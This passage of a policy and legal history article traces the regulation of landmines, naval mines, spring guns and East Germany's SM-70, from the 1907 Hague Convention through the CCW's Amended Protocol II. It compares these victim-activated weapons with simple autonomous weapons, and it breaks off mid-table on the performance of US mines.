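# Landmines, Booby Traps and the Governance of Simple Autonomous Weapons

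## What is a victim-activated weapon, and why compare it with an autonomous one?

A victim-activated weapon goes off when its victim, a person or vehicle, touches it, comes near it or is simply present. Landmines and naval mines usually work this way. So do booby traps, which kill or injure when someone disturbs an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe, such as opening a door. When the weapon explodes, perhaps years after someone decided to place it there, nobody is deciding to attack the person who set it off.

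States have been writing rules for such devices since 1907. For more than a decade they have also been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. These talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Most of them are held in the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (the "expert group").

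Some autonomous weapons rely on sophisticated artificial intelligence (AI). Simple ones select and strike targets on their own, using a fixed sensor rule or a narrow classifier (a program that sorts images, sounds or other readings into a few categories), without assessing the wider situation. Landmines are an obvious older comparison, with a long regulatory record that includes technical rules, an outright ban, exemptions for some kinds of trigger and, recently, departures from the ban.

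### From laying to firing

*What is a mine?*, a short guide from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), describes a mine as a munition designed to be placed under, on or near the ground and to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. Anti-personnel mines are designed to be set off by a person, and anti-vehicle mines by a vehicle. Diplomats often call the latter "mines other than anti-personnel mines".

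A soldier places the mine and arms it, which makes its sensor live. The sensor responds to a physical quantity, such as weight. When a reading crosses a certain threshold, the firing mechanism detonates the explosive charge almost instantly, according to FSD's *what is a landmine*, an explainer from a Swiss demining organisation. Who the victim is matters only if it affects the reading.

A weapon's target profile is the set of readings that makes it fire. For a basic mine, the profile may be just a minimum weight. More elaborate weapons combine weight with heat, shape or sound.

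A mine also has an active life, the time during which it can still fire. For an ordinary mine this can last decades, according to the GICHD. Designers can shorten it with a self-destruction mechanism, which blows the mine up at a preset time, or with self-deactivation, in which the mine irreversibly loses a component it needs, typically battery power. In March 2001 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, hosted a meeting of technical experts in Geneva. According to the ICRC's *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001), the experts pointed out that an inert mine left in the ground can still keep people off their land and can make them careless around mines in general. They also doubted that these mechanisms would be as reliable as manufacturers predicted.

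The alternative to a victim-activated weapon is a command-detonated one, which a human operator fires when they choose. The two can be physically almost identical. The GICHD notes that one common type of mine, which throws metal fragments in a single direction, can be set off either by a tripwire or on command. The fragments do the same damage either way, but an operator with a view of the road can see that the person approaching is a child and hold fire, which a tripwire cannot do.

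### Kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What it responds to | Who or what may set it off unintentionally |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Weight on the mine | Any passer-by if the threshold is low; a heavy civilian vehicle if it is high |
| Tripwire | A pull on a stretched wire, or its release | Anyone who catches the wire |
| Magnetic | Metal nearby, or the change in magnetic field as a vehicle passes | Civilian cars, tractors and ploughs |
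| Seismic | Vibration in the ground | In theory, a person walking past |
| Acoustic | The sound of an approaching target | A person, if the design is poor |
| Heat (infrared) | Heat from a moving object, or the interruption of a beam | Civilian vehicles; people, if the design is poor |

Most of this comes from the 2001 meeting and from Germany's *Sensitive Fuses for Anti-Vehicle Mines* (2003), a paper for the CCW that pooled data from 19 states. Germany sorted triggers into four groups by the danger they pose. It could not recommend tripwires for anti-vehicle mines because a person can set one off so easily. It judged that heat, seismic and acoustic sensors had to be combined with other sensors, while pressure sensors could be used alone if the threshold suited a vehicle. It placed magnetic sensors in the group that seemed "reasonably risk-free".

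The same paper warned, however, that magnetic mines carry a continuing high risk to civilian vehicles. That warning is consistent with the last verdict only because Germany was mainly asking how to stop people from setting off mines meant for vehicles. A magnetic sensor helps with that, but it does not help distinguish an army truck from a bus.

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, wrote in *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012) that weight is "a very poor proxy for military status" and that no inherent characteristic distinguishes a soldier from a civilian. Sensors measure physical quantities, and neither military status nor intention is one of them. The experts at the ICRC meeting encountered this problem when they discussed anti-handling devices, which set off a mine when someone tries to move or disarm it. Several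 thought it would be technically difficult to distinguish an accidental knock from an attempt to clear the mine.

A mine that combines sensors, firing only when it detects both the right sound and the right magnetic reading, will ignore much of what would set off a cheaper one. The experts wanted to see more of these mines, but said they were very expensive to produce. Moyes was more sceptical, at least about some air- and artillery-delivered munitions that detect the heat of military vehicles. Their makers and users had not made clear how often civilian vehicles might give off a similar heat signature.

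### Three rules of the law of war

Three rules on attacks in international humanitarian law, or the law of war, come up repeatedly in arguments over mines and autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an October 2025 position paper that has since been updated, sets out how these rules apply to weapons that fire without an operator.

Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Under the same duty, a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to resist is no longer a lawful target. A person's status can therefore change in seconds, and the signs are often ambiguous. The ICRC observes that, to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands might look much like one about to shoulder it and fire.

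The proportionality rule allows an attack on a lawful target to harm civilians unless the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must judge this in advance, and both the harm and the advantage depend on time and place. A mined road may carry an army convoy at dawn and market traffic two hours later.

Precautions in attack are the practical steps that put the other two rules into effect. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, warn them where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. The user of a mine with no remote control has no way to call off an attack. The ICRC holds that a built-in feature such as self-deactivation does not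 by itself satisfy the duty. If another available weapon would let a person intervene before the strike, the rule may require attackers to use that weapon instead.

All three rules depend on a person judging a particular attack. Lawyers disagree about when that attack begins if the weapon fires weeks after the person has left. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, the last point at which a human can assess anything. On this view, whoever activates the weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets, area and duration.

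### From the pressure mine to systems that assess context

It helps to place weapons on a scale of autonomy, with the pressure mine at the bottom. Whether such a mine is autonomous at all is disputed. Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field?*, argues that at least an anti-personnel mine with a tripwire is not autonomous, because it is either off or on and does not select targets. The ICRC calls mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons" because they detect a person or object and explode without human intervention. Sauer's position is hard to defend, since any weight threshold is a selection rule, though a terrible one if it is low enough for anyone to trigger the mine. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find that the usual definition includes landmines, but they consider it too broad for most purposes and prefer to treat autonomy as a sliding scale. How the treaty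 talks deal with mines is a separate, legal question.

The next example is an anti-vehicle mine with several sensors, imagined by Frank Sauer, a German researcher on military technology. He starts from an existing German mine of Cold War design that sits beside a road and fires when a vehicle compresses a fibre-optic cable. A tank sets it off and a car normally does not, but a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might. The successor would also check the target's silhouette, heat and sound with a trained classifier, and fire only if everything matched one model of Russian tank. An operator could switch it off remotely. Sauer argues that more autonomy is better than less in this narrow case. His argument is persuasive within that limit, but it does not settle how many false alarms are acceptable from a system that works on probabilities, or what happens when an enemy feeds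 it misleading inputs.

A sentry gun falls in the middle. It sits on a fixed mount, its cameras or heat sensors cover a strip of ground, and in automatic mode it can fire at whatever enters. Unlike a mine, it can fire many times, and a person can supervise it. Militaries already run defensive guns against incoming missiles in roughly this way. Armies have used mines with far less restraint than autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons in use have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time, and most operate where civilians are absent.

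A drone that attacks whatever its narrow image classifier labels a target is further up the scale. The drone's target profile may be no more detailed than that of Sauer's imagined mine, but the drone searches for targets that match it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not widely.

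At the top would be a system that assesses context, one that could recognise a surrender or work out why a civilian is carrying a crate out of a barracks. The ICRC doubts that anyone can reduce such judgements to code. Britain's defence ministry once used "autonomous" only for systems close to this, those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that so narrow a definition is of little use for regulation. The draft before the expert group in 2026 sets a lower threshold. As the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains, it covers weapon systems able to "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator stepping in. The group has argued for two years over whether to include "identify".

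Weapons on the lower rungs differ from sophisticated AI partly because they follow a fixed rule. The same reading should produce the same result throughout the weapon's life, although wear and misuse can shift a mine's threshold. These weapons also take few inputs and don't learn in use. A classifier may have learned from many images beforehand, but it doesn't change after the weapon leaves the factory. Lundgren and Wood treat learning in use as a separate, optional feature, and think weapons with it would probably be illegal because nobody could test them properly. Simple weapons also tend to be cheap, so an army can put out large numbers of them.

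The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Simplicity has one legal advantage here, because anyone can explain what makes a pressure mine go off, but the mine's user still cannot predict who will step on it.

Mines and simple autonomous weapons are comparable because the person using either one commits to an attack before knowing who the victim will be. A soldier laying a mine and an operator launching a drone with an image classifier each choose a place, a period and a description of the target, which is a weight for the mine and a type of image for the drone. The weapon then hits whatever first fits that description. Moyes argued in 2012 that if states accept mines that may strike civilian vehicles, so long as laying them was proportionate overall, the same reasoning would permit armed machines that move around hitting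 military and civilian vehicles at random.

### Timeline

- **1907:** The eighth Hague Convention restricts naval contact mines and requires certain of them to become harmless once their users lose control of them.
- **1980:** States adopt the CCW, with a Protocol II on mines, booby traps and other devices.
- **1996:** Amended Protocol II tightens those rules, with requirements on fencing, monitoring and active life.
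- **1997:** The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans anti-personnel mines outright.
- **2026:** The CCW's parties give the expert group two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and leave open whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

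## How were self-firing devices restrained before 1980?

Hague Convention VIII of 1907, the earliest treaty on weapons that fire by themselves, applied only at sea. By then, English and American lawmakers and judges had spent decades arguing over guns that landowners rigged against poachers and thieves. East Germany later fixed similar devices to its border fence. After reunification, German courts convicted some of the leaders responsible.

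### Naval mines and the Hague conference

Early twentieth-century contact mines floated freely or were anchored, and exploded when a ship struck them. Russia and Japan were the first to use them on a large scale, in their war of 1904–5. *Mines*, an article by the historian Richard Dunley on the failure of early arms control, describes how the mines sank warships very effectively but also sank neutral merchant ships. Some broke loose and drifted down the coast of China, which had taken no part in the war. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the Chinese delegation reported that mines had killed between five and six hundred Chinese civilians.

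Newspaper readers in Britain and the United States were outraged, and many people expected the conference to agree on a ban or at least very tight limits. Britain, whose navy was the world's largest and had the most to lose from a cheap weapon that could sink a battleship, pressed for a ban. Germany resisted, as expected. Dunley gives more weight to American opposition, which was a surprise because American politicians had condemned the Russian and Japanese minefields. The US government eventually decided that such a cheap and flexible weapon was worth keeping.

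The delegates settled for the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), usually called Hague Convention VIII. They conceded in its preamble that "the existing position of affairs" made it impossible to forbid the mines (quoted from the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian).

Article I requires unanchored mines to be built to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. The one-hour limit was a forerunner of the self-deactivation standards that later treaties set for some landmines. The rule on broken moorings directly addressed China's complaint, but Article I sets no time limit for mines that stay on their moorings.

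Article II forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". The word "sole" left a loophole, because a commander needed only a second purpose, such as the chance of hitting a warship, and almost any large port would provide one.

Under Article III, navies that use anchored mines must take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping. They promise to do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time, but the article doesn't specify how long. If they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone "as soon as military exigencies permit", which leaves the timing to the navy. Article IV applies the same rules to neutral states and requires them to give notice in advance. Article V requires each power to remove its own mines after the war and to tell the enemy where it laid anchored mines off the enemy's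 coast. Article VI lets states whose mines fall short of the standard convert them "as soon as possible", without setting a deadline.

Article VII weakened the convention most. The convention applies only between its parties, and only if every state fighting in the war is a party, so a single non-party in the war could release all the others from its rules. Russia, which had laid many of the mines, and China, which had suffered from them, did not sign.

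The remaining articles are mostly procedural, but two show that the delegates considered the convention provisional. It was to run for seven years and then continue for any state that did not withdraw, and the parties promised to reopen the question six months before the seven years ended. The convention entered into force in January 1910, so they were due to reopen the question in July 1916, during the First World War.

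Germany laid mines from the start of the First World War with little regard for neutrals. The British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, called mines "a hellish device", yet within weeks his cabinet was discussing how to use them specifically against neutral ships. By October 1914 he had ordered mining "on a Napoleonic scale".

Dunley's explanation is largely that mines were cheap and effective. Arms control also depends on trust and accountability, and a weapon that fires with nobody present makes it somewhat easier for its owner to deny responsibility. Each navy expected its enemies to lay mines, so each prepared to lay its own. Dunley concludes that moral agreement against a weapon is not enough to restrain its use. The disadvantages of using it must also outweigh the benefits, and states must see enough of what others are doing to trust the rules.

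This argument is convincing for Britain, where almost everyone condemned mines and the government used them anyway. It is harder to say what 1914 shows about treaties. Under Article VII, the rules applied only if every country in the war had joined the treaty, and Russia had not, so the war did not test whether navies would obey rules that bound them.

According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article that surveys what states have done with mines, the convention has never strictly applied in any war. It also covers only contact mines, not modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field or sound. The article still finds that the convention has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

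Lawyers invoked it again in 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran. Nevitt (2026), in *Legal and Operational Issues in the Strait of Hormuz*, cited it in March, when it was still uncertain whether Iran was laying mines in the strait. In April, Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* assessed Iran's conduct against each duty. Iranian crews had reportedly laid mines from small boats in the dark, without mapping them, and some had drifted. The article therefore concluded that Iran had not taken proper precautions, had not told sailors where the danger lay and could not now make the mines harmless. The number of mines may have been small. Gulf News' *Iran's Hormuz trap* (2026) relayed American reports of at least a dozen by 23 March.

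The argument is weak as treaty law but stronger as customary law. Iran signed in 1907, as Persia, but Article VII would require every belligerent, including Israel, to be a party, and the text would not cover any influence mines. In support of the customary argument, *Mined and Blockaded* cites a 1986 judgment in which the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken customary law by mining Nicaraguan harbours without giving notice.

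### Spring guns and the absent owner

A spring gun is a firearm, often a shotgun, rigged to fire when a person trips a wire or opens a door. English landowners set them in the years after the Napoleonic Wars, when people often trespassed to find food, according to the Court of Appeal in *R v Cockburn* (2008).

In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man gathering nuts in a wood trod on a wire, and a spring gun wounded him. He had been warned that the owner kept nine or ten such guns there. The judges accepted that the owner could not lawfully have wounded the man if he had been there himself, but they still found for the owner. Under an old maxim, nobody may do indirectly what he may not do directly. Justice Holroyd held that it did not apply, because a trespasser who knew about the guns had in law fired the shot himself, and the absent owner had no means of preventing it. Justice Best worried that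 if landowners could not protect their game, they would no longer live in the country, and their poor neighbours would lose their kindness.

A bill against spring guns failed in the Commons in April 1826 by one vote, 25 to 24. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the home secretary, Robert Peel, argued that anyone who defended a spring gun as a punishment for trespass might as well defend blowing up a whole gang of poachers with a mine. In the Lords the following year, Lord Suffield said that the guns hit innocent people at least nine times out of ten. His evidence was anecdotal: one gun had just shot the gamekeeper who set it, and another had shot a boy driving sheep out of a wood. Lord Wharncliffe, who was willing to support a general ban, also relied on anecdote when he disputed the claim that the guns caused violence. He said that someone had murdered one of his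 keepers before he began using the guns, and that he had had no fights with poachers since.

The 1827 bill at first covered only woods and plantations. Several peers objected that this would seem to make spring guns lawful everywhere else, and the final law applied generally. It made it a crime to set a spring gun, man-trap or other "engine" calculated to kill or cause grievous injury, except in a dwelling house at night. Parliament re-enacted it in 1861, in wording that has no exception for owners who put up a warning.

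Courts later differed over what counted as an "engine". In a 1964 case, a man had wired a French window to give his wife a severe electric shock, and the judges held that this was not an engine because it was not mechanical. The court in *Cockburn* took a broader view and upheld the conviction of a man whose shed door released a swinging metal plate studded with four-inch nails, which had struck an army officer in the arm. Any law that describes the mechanism is open to this kind of argument when somebody builds a device that works differently.

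Civil claims for damages took longer to succeed. In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), thieves had taken flowers and roots from a walled garden, and the owner set up a spring gun with wires across the paths and no notice. The gun shot a man who had gone in to fetch a stray peafowl. This time the court found for the victim, and Justice Burrough restored the maxim that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly." But the ruling still depended on the missing notice. *A common law principle*, from Australia's law reform commission (ALRC), describes the case as outlawing the deliberate maiming of a trespasser only where there was no prior warning.

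The best reply to *Ilott* came from the Supreme Court of Connecticut in *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840), in which a man had warned his neighbour and then scattered poisoned meal for the neighbour's trespassing fowls. Judge Sherman used the case to rebut the English reasoning. The nut-gatherer did not intend to be shot, but the owner did intend to shoot whoever trod on the wire. English lawyers also agreed that the owner would have been liable if he had set the gun across a path that a neighbour was entitled to use, even if he had told the neighbour about it. Yet the neighbour would have set off the gun in the same way as the trespasser, so who set it off could not decide either case.

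Sherman also rejected the argument that a warning justified setting a spring gun. If notice were enough to justify a penalty, a state could punish every offence with death, because offenders can always avoid the penalty by obeying the law. Even under such a code, a jury would hear the case first. With a spring gun, "death is inflicted without the interposition of any intelligent being", and the gun can kill a "poor insane wanderer" as easily as a poacher.

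The best-known modern case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). After ten years of break-ins at an empty farmhouse, Edward and Bertha Briney tied a shotgun to a bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door and lost much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the supreme court upheld the verdict.

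The court relied on a standard summary of American law, under which a landowner may not do "indirectly and by a mechanical device" what the owner could not do in person. Under the same passage, giving a warning does not create a right to install such a device. The court did not need this second rule, because the Brineys had posted no warning of the gun. One judge dissented, partly because the Brineys said they had meant only to frighten intruders and the jury had never properly considered their intent.

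Another textbook the court quoted would allow a spring gun against people whom the owner, if present, could lawfully injure in the same way, which might include a violent attacker. But a spring gun fires at whoever opens the door, and the court listed earlier cases in which spring guns had killed a policeman entering an unlocked shop and a boy at a chili stand. Iowa's statute, the Iowa Code's *Defense of property*, does not protect the use of any spring gun or trap left "unattended and unsupervised". *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) considers what *Katko* implies for machines that guard property today.

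The maxim needs some adjustment to apply to war. A soldier may shoot an enemy soldier on sight, though a landowner may not do the same to a thief, so the maxim would not rule out a mine that killed only enemy troops. But a real mine can also kill a farmer who steps on it, and no soldier could lawfully have aimed at the farmer.

### The SM-70 on the inner German border

About two and a half million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961. The government then built the Berlin Wall and fortified its border with West Germany, adding anti-personnel mines and, from the early 1970s, the SM-70. This was a fragmentation mine mounted on the border fence, and a pull on a wire strung along the fence set it off. Each one pointed into East German territory, according to the Stasi-Mediathek's *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70* (1976), a secret police file with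 an archivist's introduction.

The device on the border fence mostly hit East Germans trying to leave. The European Court of Human Rights' *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) names four men, aged 20 to 28, whom fragmentation mines killed between 1973 and 1984. One of them, Wolfgang Vogler, lay wounded for twenty minutes before guards dragged him to a lorry, and he reached a hospital two hours after that. Spring guns in woods shot gamekeepers and farm boys by mistake, but at a closed border fence the crude trigger hit roughly the people its owners intended, so the wrong lay in their decision to kill those people.

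There is no firm total for deaths caused by the SM-70. Berlin prosecutors counted 33 deaths from mine explosions after August 1961, but their figure, reprinted by the German schoolbook publisher Klett, does not separate deaths caused by the SM-70 from those caused by mines in the ground. The historians Hertle and Sälter (2006) explain that the East German authorities hid deaths wherever they could, sometimes even from the families, and that observers in the West often could not tell whether someone the guards carried away was dead.

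East Germany also denied that the SM-70 existed. Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner living in the West, set out to prove that it did. In March 1976 he set one off from a safe distance to see how it worked, and two nights later he removed another from the fence. A secret police squad shot him dead when he returned to take more at the end of April.

In October 1983 the East German leader, Erich Honecker, announced that East Germany would remove the devices. Workers had removed all of them, about 60,000, by the end of 1984 and the landmines by July 1985. Chronik der Mauer, a German history site on the Wall, attributes the decision to the CCW, which took effect for East Germany in December 1983 and whose Protocol II forbids aiming mines and similar devices at civilians. The treaty probably mattered, but the government also needed money. West Germany had guaranteed it a bank loan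 of a billion marks in the summer of 1983, and many Germans saw the dismantling as part of what it gave in return. A fragmentation mine killed Frank Mater, aged 20, in March 1984, before the work was finished.

Removing the devices did not end the killing, because the guards still had orders to protect the border at all costs. In December 1984 two of them shot Michael-Horst Schmidt in the back as he climbed the Berlin Wall, and their superiors congratulated them.

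After reunification, German courts convicted Fritz Streletz and Heinz Kessler, two senior members of the council that had set border policy, over deaths from both mines and gunfire. The highest criminal court classed them as indirect principals, people who commit a crime through others. The orders to lay mines and to shoot depended on their council's decisions, and they knew that people were dying as a result, though neither had laid a mine or fired a shot himself. They argued that East German law had permitted this at the time, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected that argument in 2001.

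## What did the 1980 and 1996 protocols require of mines and booby traps?

The CCW was the first treaty since the 1920s to regulate conventional weapons, and its rules on mines may have helped rid the East German border of its SM-70s. *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Mathews, 2001) traces the treaty partly to public concern about the weapons used in the Indochina war. Sweden, Mexico and several other countries wanted to ban anti-personnel mines. The United States, the Soviet Union and their larger allies opposed strict rules or wanted to negotiate them elsewhere. Because the negotiators decided by consensus, they settled for a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Protocol II regulates how armies use mines and booby traps but bans no type of mine outright.

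### The 1980 rules

The ICRC's text of the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1980) bars armies from aiming mines, booby traps or similar devices at civilians or placing them indiscriminately. In a town where ground fighting is neither under way nor imminent, armies may use hand-laid mines and booby traps only close to an enemy military objective, or with fences, sentries or other measures to protect civilians.

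These rules covered only international wars. Matheson, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *International Law and Anti-Personnel Land Mines* (1995) that most mine casualties of the previous two decades had occurred in internal wars.

The recording duties were vague. An army had to record "pre-planned" minefields and "large-scale" pre-planned use of booby traps, but the protocol defined neither term. For all other mines, including those buried hastily during a retreat, the army only had to "endeavour" to keep records. The attached guidelines suggested describing a minefield's location relative to a single reference point.

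The 1980 protocol set almost no limit on how long a mine could stay live. A hand-laid mine could stay live indefinitely. For remotely delivered mines, which aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance, an army had to either record their location accurately or fit a mechanism to neutralise them. A scattered mine could therefore also stay live for decades if its location had been recorded.

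The protocol set no standard for making mines detectable, no limit on exporting them and no punishment for misusing them. Mathews thinks it failed in the 1980s less because of its wording than because few countries had accepted the rules, many ignored them, and mines had become cheaper and easier to obtain. Only 29 states had joined the CCW by the end of 1991. Goldblat points out in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons* that Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia, Mozambique and Somalia were still outside it four years later. But joining would have done little for Angola or Cambodia, because the rules did not yet apply to civil wars.

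### Cheap mines against expensive ones

By the early 1990s, anti-personnel mines were killing or severely injuring as many as 27,000 people a year, by some estimates. France asked in 1993 for a conference to review the treaty, and the conference opened in Vienna in September 1995. In three weeks of talks, delegates agreed to ban blinding laser weapons but did not reach agreement on mines. The United Nations (1996) attributed this to too many proposals and too little time, and said that many of the difficulties concerned technical terms, military perspectives and existing stocks.

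Countries' negotiating positions depended heavily on the mines they already had. According to Wurst's *Land Mines* (1996), countries that made sophisticated mines wanted to restrict cheap ones, while countries that relied on cheap mines wanted to restrict sophisticated ones. The United States proposed that all scattered mines should destroy themselves, and that armies should keep any long-lived anti-personnel mines inside fenced and monitored fields. It suggested that mines should self-destruct within 30 days, and that a back-up should make any surviving mines inert within 120 days. American scatterable mines were already designed to meet these limits. Their longest usual setting was 15 days and their batteries were supposed to die within 120, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress.

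The United States also proposed that every mine contain at least the equivalent of 8 grams of metal, so that a detector could find it. More than four million of its own mines contained less, but Matheson thought it would be cheap and easy to tape a small metal disk to each. India and China, which had large stocks of such mines, rejected this requirement. Russia, China and Pakistan rejected the self-destruct rules. Russia could not readily alter its "butterfly" mines, a type used in large numbers in Afghanistan, to comply.

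India also opposed the American position. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996), its delegate argued that nobody could map scattered mines accurately, whether or not they destroyed themselves. India wanted to ban scattered mines, and all mines in internal wars, but keep anti-personnel mines for long-term border defence. Mexico, which wanted a total ban, complained that the self-destruct rules would eliminate inexpensive mines and promote costly ones. India's position suited its own stocks, but its point about mapping was sound. The final text requires only the estimated location of scattered mines.

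Under the consensus rule, any party could block a new text. Suter wrote in *Land Mines and the 1981 Inhumane Weapons Convention* that the conference "could only go as fast as its slowest participants". After two more sessions in Geneva, delegates adopted Amended Protocol II on 3 May 1996. Russia, China and Pakistan accepted the technical standards, but they won the right to postpone some of them for up to nine years after the protocol took effect. Australia's delegate called this right a precondition for agreement. Croatia's delegate regretted that negotiators had also lowered the required reliability of self-destruction to 90 per cent. An American proposal for inspections after credible reports of violations was not adopted.

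Switzerland's delegate correctly calculated that the real delay would be 11 or 12 years, because the protocol would need two or three years to take effect. It entered into force in December 1998, so a state could wait until December 2007 to meet the postponed duties.

The ICRC called the new limits on use "woefully inadequate" and predicted that they would encourage a new generation of mines, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting (Second Part)* (1996). About 40 states already favoured a total ban, and Canada invited them to a meeting in Ottawa that led to the Mine Ban Treaty the following year. But the weaker deal influenced some countries that wanted to keep their mines. Pakistan's delegate announced that his government had frozen production of a type of remotely delivered mine that would not meet the new standards, and had ordered an end to production of undetectable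 mines.

### What Amended Protocol II requires

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) applies to internal armed conflicts as well as international ones, but not to riots or isolated violence. In a civil war on the territory of a state that has joined the protocol, it binds every party to the conflict, including rebels who never agreed to it.

The 1996 protocol's general rules on placing mines are more specific than those of 1980. If soldiers are unsure whether a house, school or place of worship is in military use, they must presume that it is not. They may not treat several separate military objectives in a town as one large target. They must consider how a minefield will affect civilians for as long as it exists, and whether they could feasibly use something else. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), an article in the Yale Law Journal, proposes the protocol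 as a model for autonomous weapons. But these rules leave commanders considerable discretion. The United States declared at the closing meeting that an area of land could itself be a military objective if denying it to the enemy offered a definite advantage, and armies lay most minefields to deny ground to the enemy.

**Detectability.** Armies may not use anti-personnel mines that commonly available detectors cannot find. Each mine must give at least as strong a signal as 8 grams of iron in a single piece. Manufacturers must build this into any mine they make after 1 January 1997. Soldiers can attach metal to older mines before laying them, as long as it is hard to remove. States could postpone the requirement only for these older mines. Anti-vehicle mines are exempt. Mexico's delegate objected that detectability would help with clearance but would not spare a single victim while the mine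 was still in the ground.

If an army lays anti-personnel mines by hand and they don't meet the self-destruct and self-deactivation standards, the 1996 protocol requires it to mark the edge of the minefield, keep civilians out with a fence or other means, and have soldiers monitor the area. Before leaving, the army must clear the minefield or hand it over to another state's forces that accept these duties. Warning signs must meet a minimum size and be red or orange with a yellow reflecting border. Mines that throw fragments in a narrow arc can go without the fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close by and keeps civilians away.

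These duties lapse if an enemy attack forces the army out. Whoever captures the ground must then protect civilians as far as feasible, but might not know where the mines are. The exception is hard to avoid, since a retreating army cannot maintain a fence, but it leaves civilians least protected when front lines are moving.

**Recording.** Armies must now record all mines and booby traps, using at least two reference points. Where feasible, they must record the exact position of each hand-laid mine or each row. They must also note each booby trap's precise location and how it works. Once the fighting stops, each side must use its records to protect civilians and share those for areas it no longer controls. It may withhold some of these for security reasons while either side's troops remain on the other's territory.

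Remotely delivered anti-personnel mines must meet the self-destruct and self-deactivation standards, even if an army fences the area. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". China's delegate said at the closing meeting that his country understood this wording not to prohibit anti-vehicle mines without an effective mechanism. The Arms Control Association's *Anti-Vehicle Mines Proposal Falters* reports that a later attempt to negotiate firmer rules stalled when several countries, led by China and Russia, objected.

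**Transfers.** States may not supply anyone with mines that the protocol forbids them to use. They may supply other mines only to states or authorised state agencies, which rules out supplying rebel groups. States may supply anti-personnel mines to a state outside the protocol only if the recipient agrees to apply its rules. The nine-year delay did not apply to exports, so a country could keep using old undetectable mines during that period but could not export them.

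**Criminal sanctions.** States must ensure that they can punish anyone who, in an armed conflict, breaks the rules and wilfully kills or seriously injures civilians. This duty is fairly narrow and might not cover an officer who carelessly leaves a minefield unmarked, depending on how a court interprets "wilfully". States must also train their soldiers in the rules.

### The limits for 10,000 mines

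The protocol's Technical Annex sets numerical limits for the self-destruct standard. No more than 10 per cent of armed anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them arm, up to 1,000 may be left after 30 days, and at most 10 may still work after 120 days.

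The back-up mechanism, usually a battery that runs down, has to account for the difference. If 1,000 mines fail to destroy themselves, it must disable at least 990 of them. In general:

*share still working after 120 days = share that fails to self-destruct × share of those in which the back-up also fails*

At the limit this is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. A better self-destruct mechanism allows a weaker back-up. If only 2 per cent of mines failed to destroy themselves, the back-up could fail in 5 per cent of those. Engineers cannot test the two mechanisms separately and multiply their failure rates, because the same fault may affect both. A hard landing might break both, while a battery that dies early could stop a mine from destroying itself but also stop it from firing at anyone.

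The annex sets no intermediate target between day 30 and day 120, so as many as 1,000 mines could remain live for most of the next three months. It counts only "activated" mines, which excludes any that never armed, and it does not count mines that no longer work but still contain explosive. At the limit, 990 inert mines could remain on the ground and still need clearing.

The annex also regulates how manufacturers design and build mines, but it doesn't prescribe a test. An army would have to test about 3,000 mines without finding a live one to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the one-in-a-thousand limit.

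### How real mines performed

Some of the best evidence comes from American mines, including those used in the Gulf War of 1991, before the limits existed. US forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in that war, both anti-personnel and anti-vehicle. The GAO report collected these results:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
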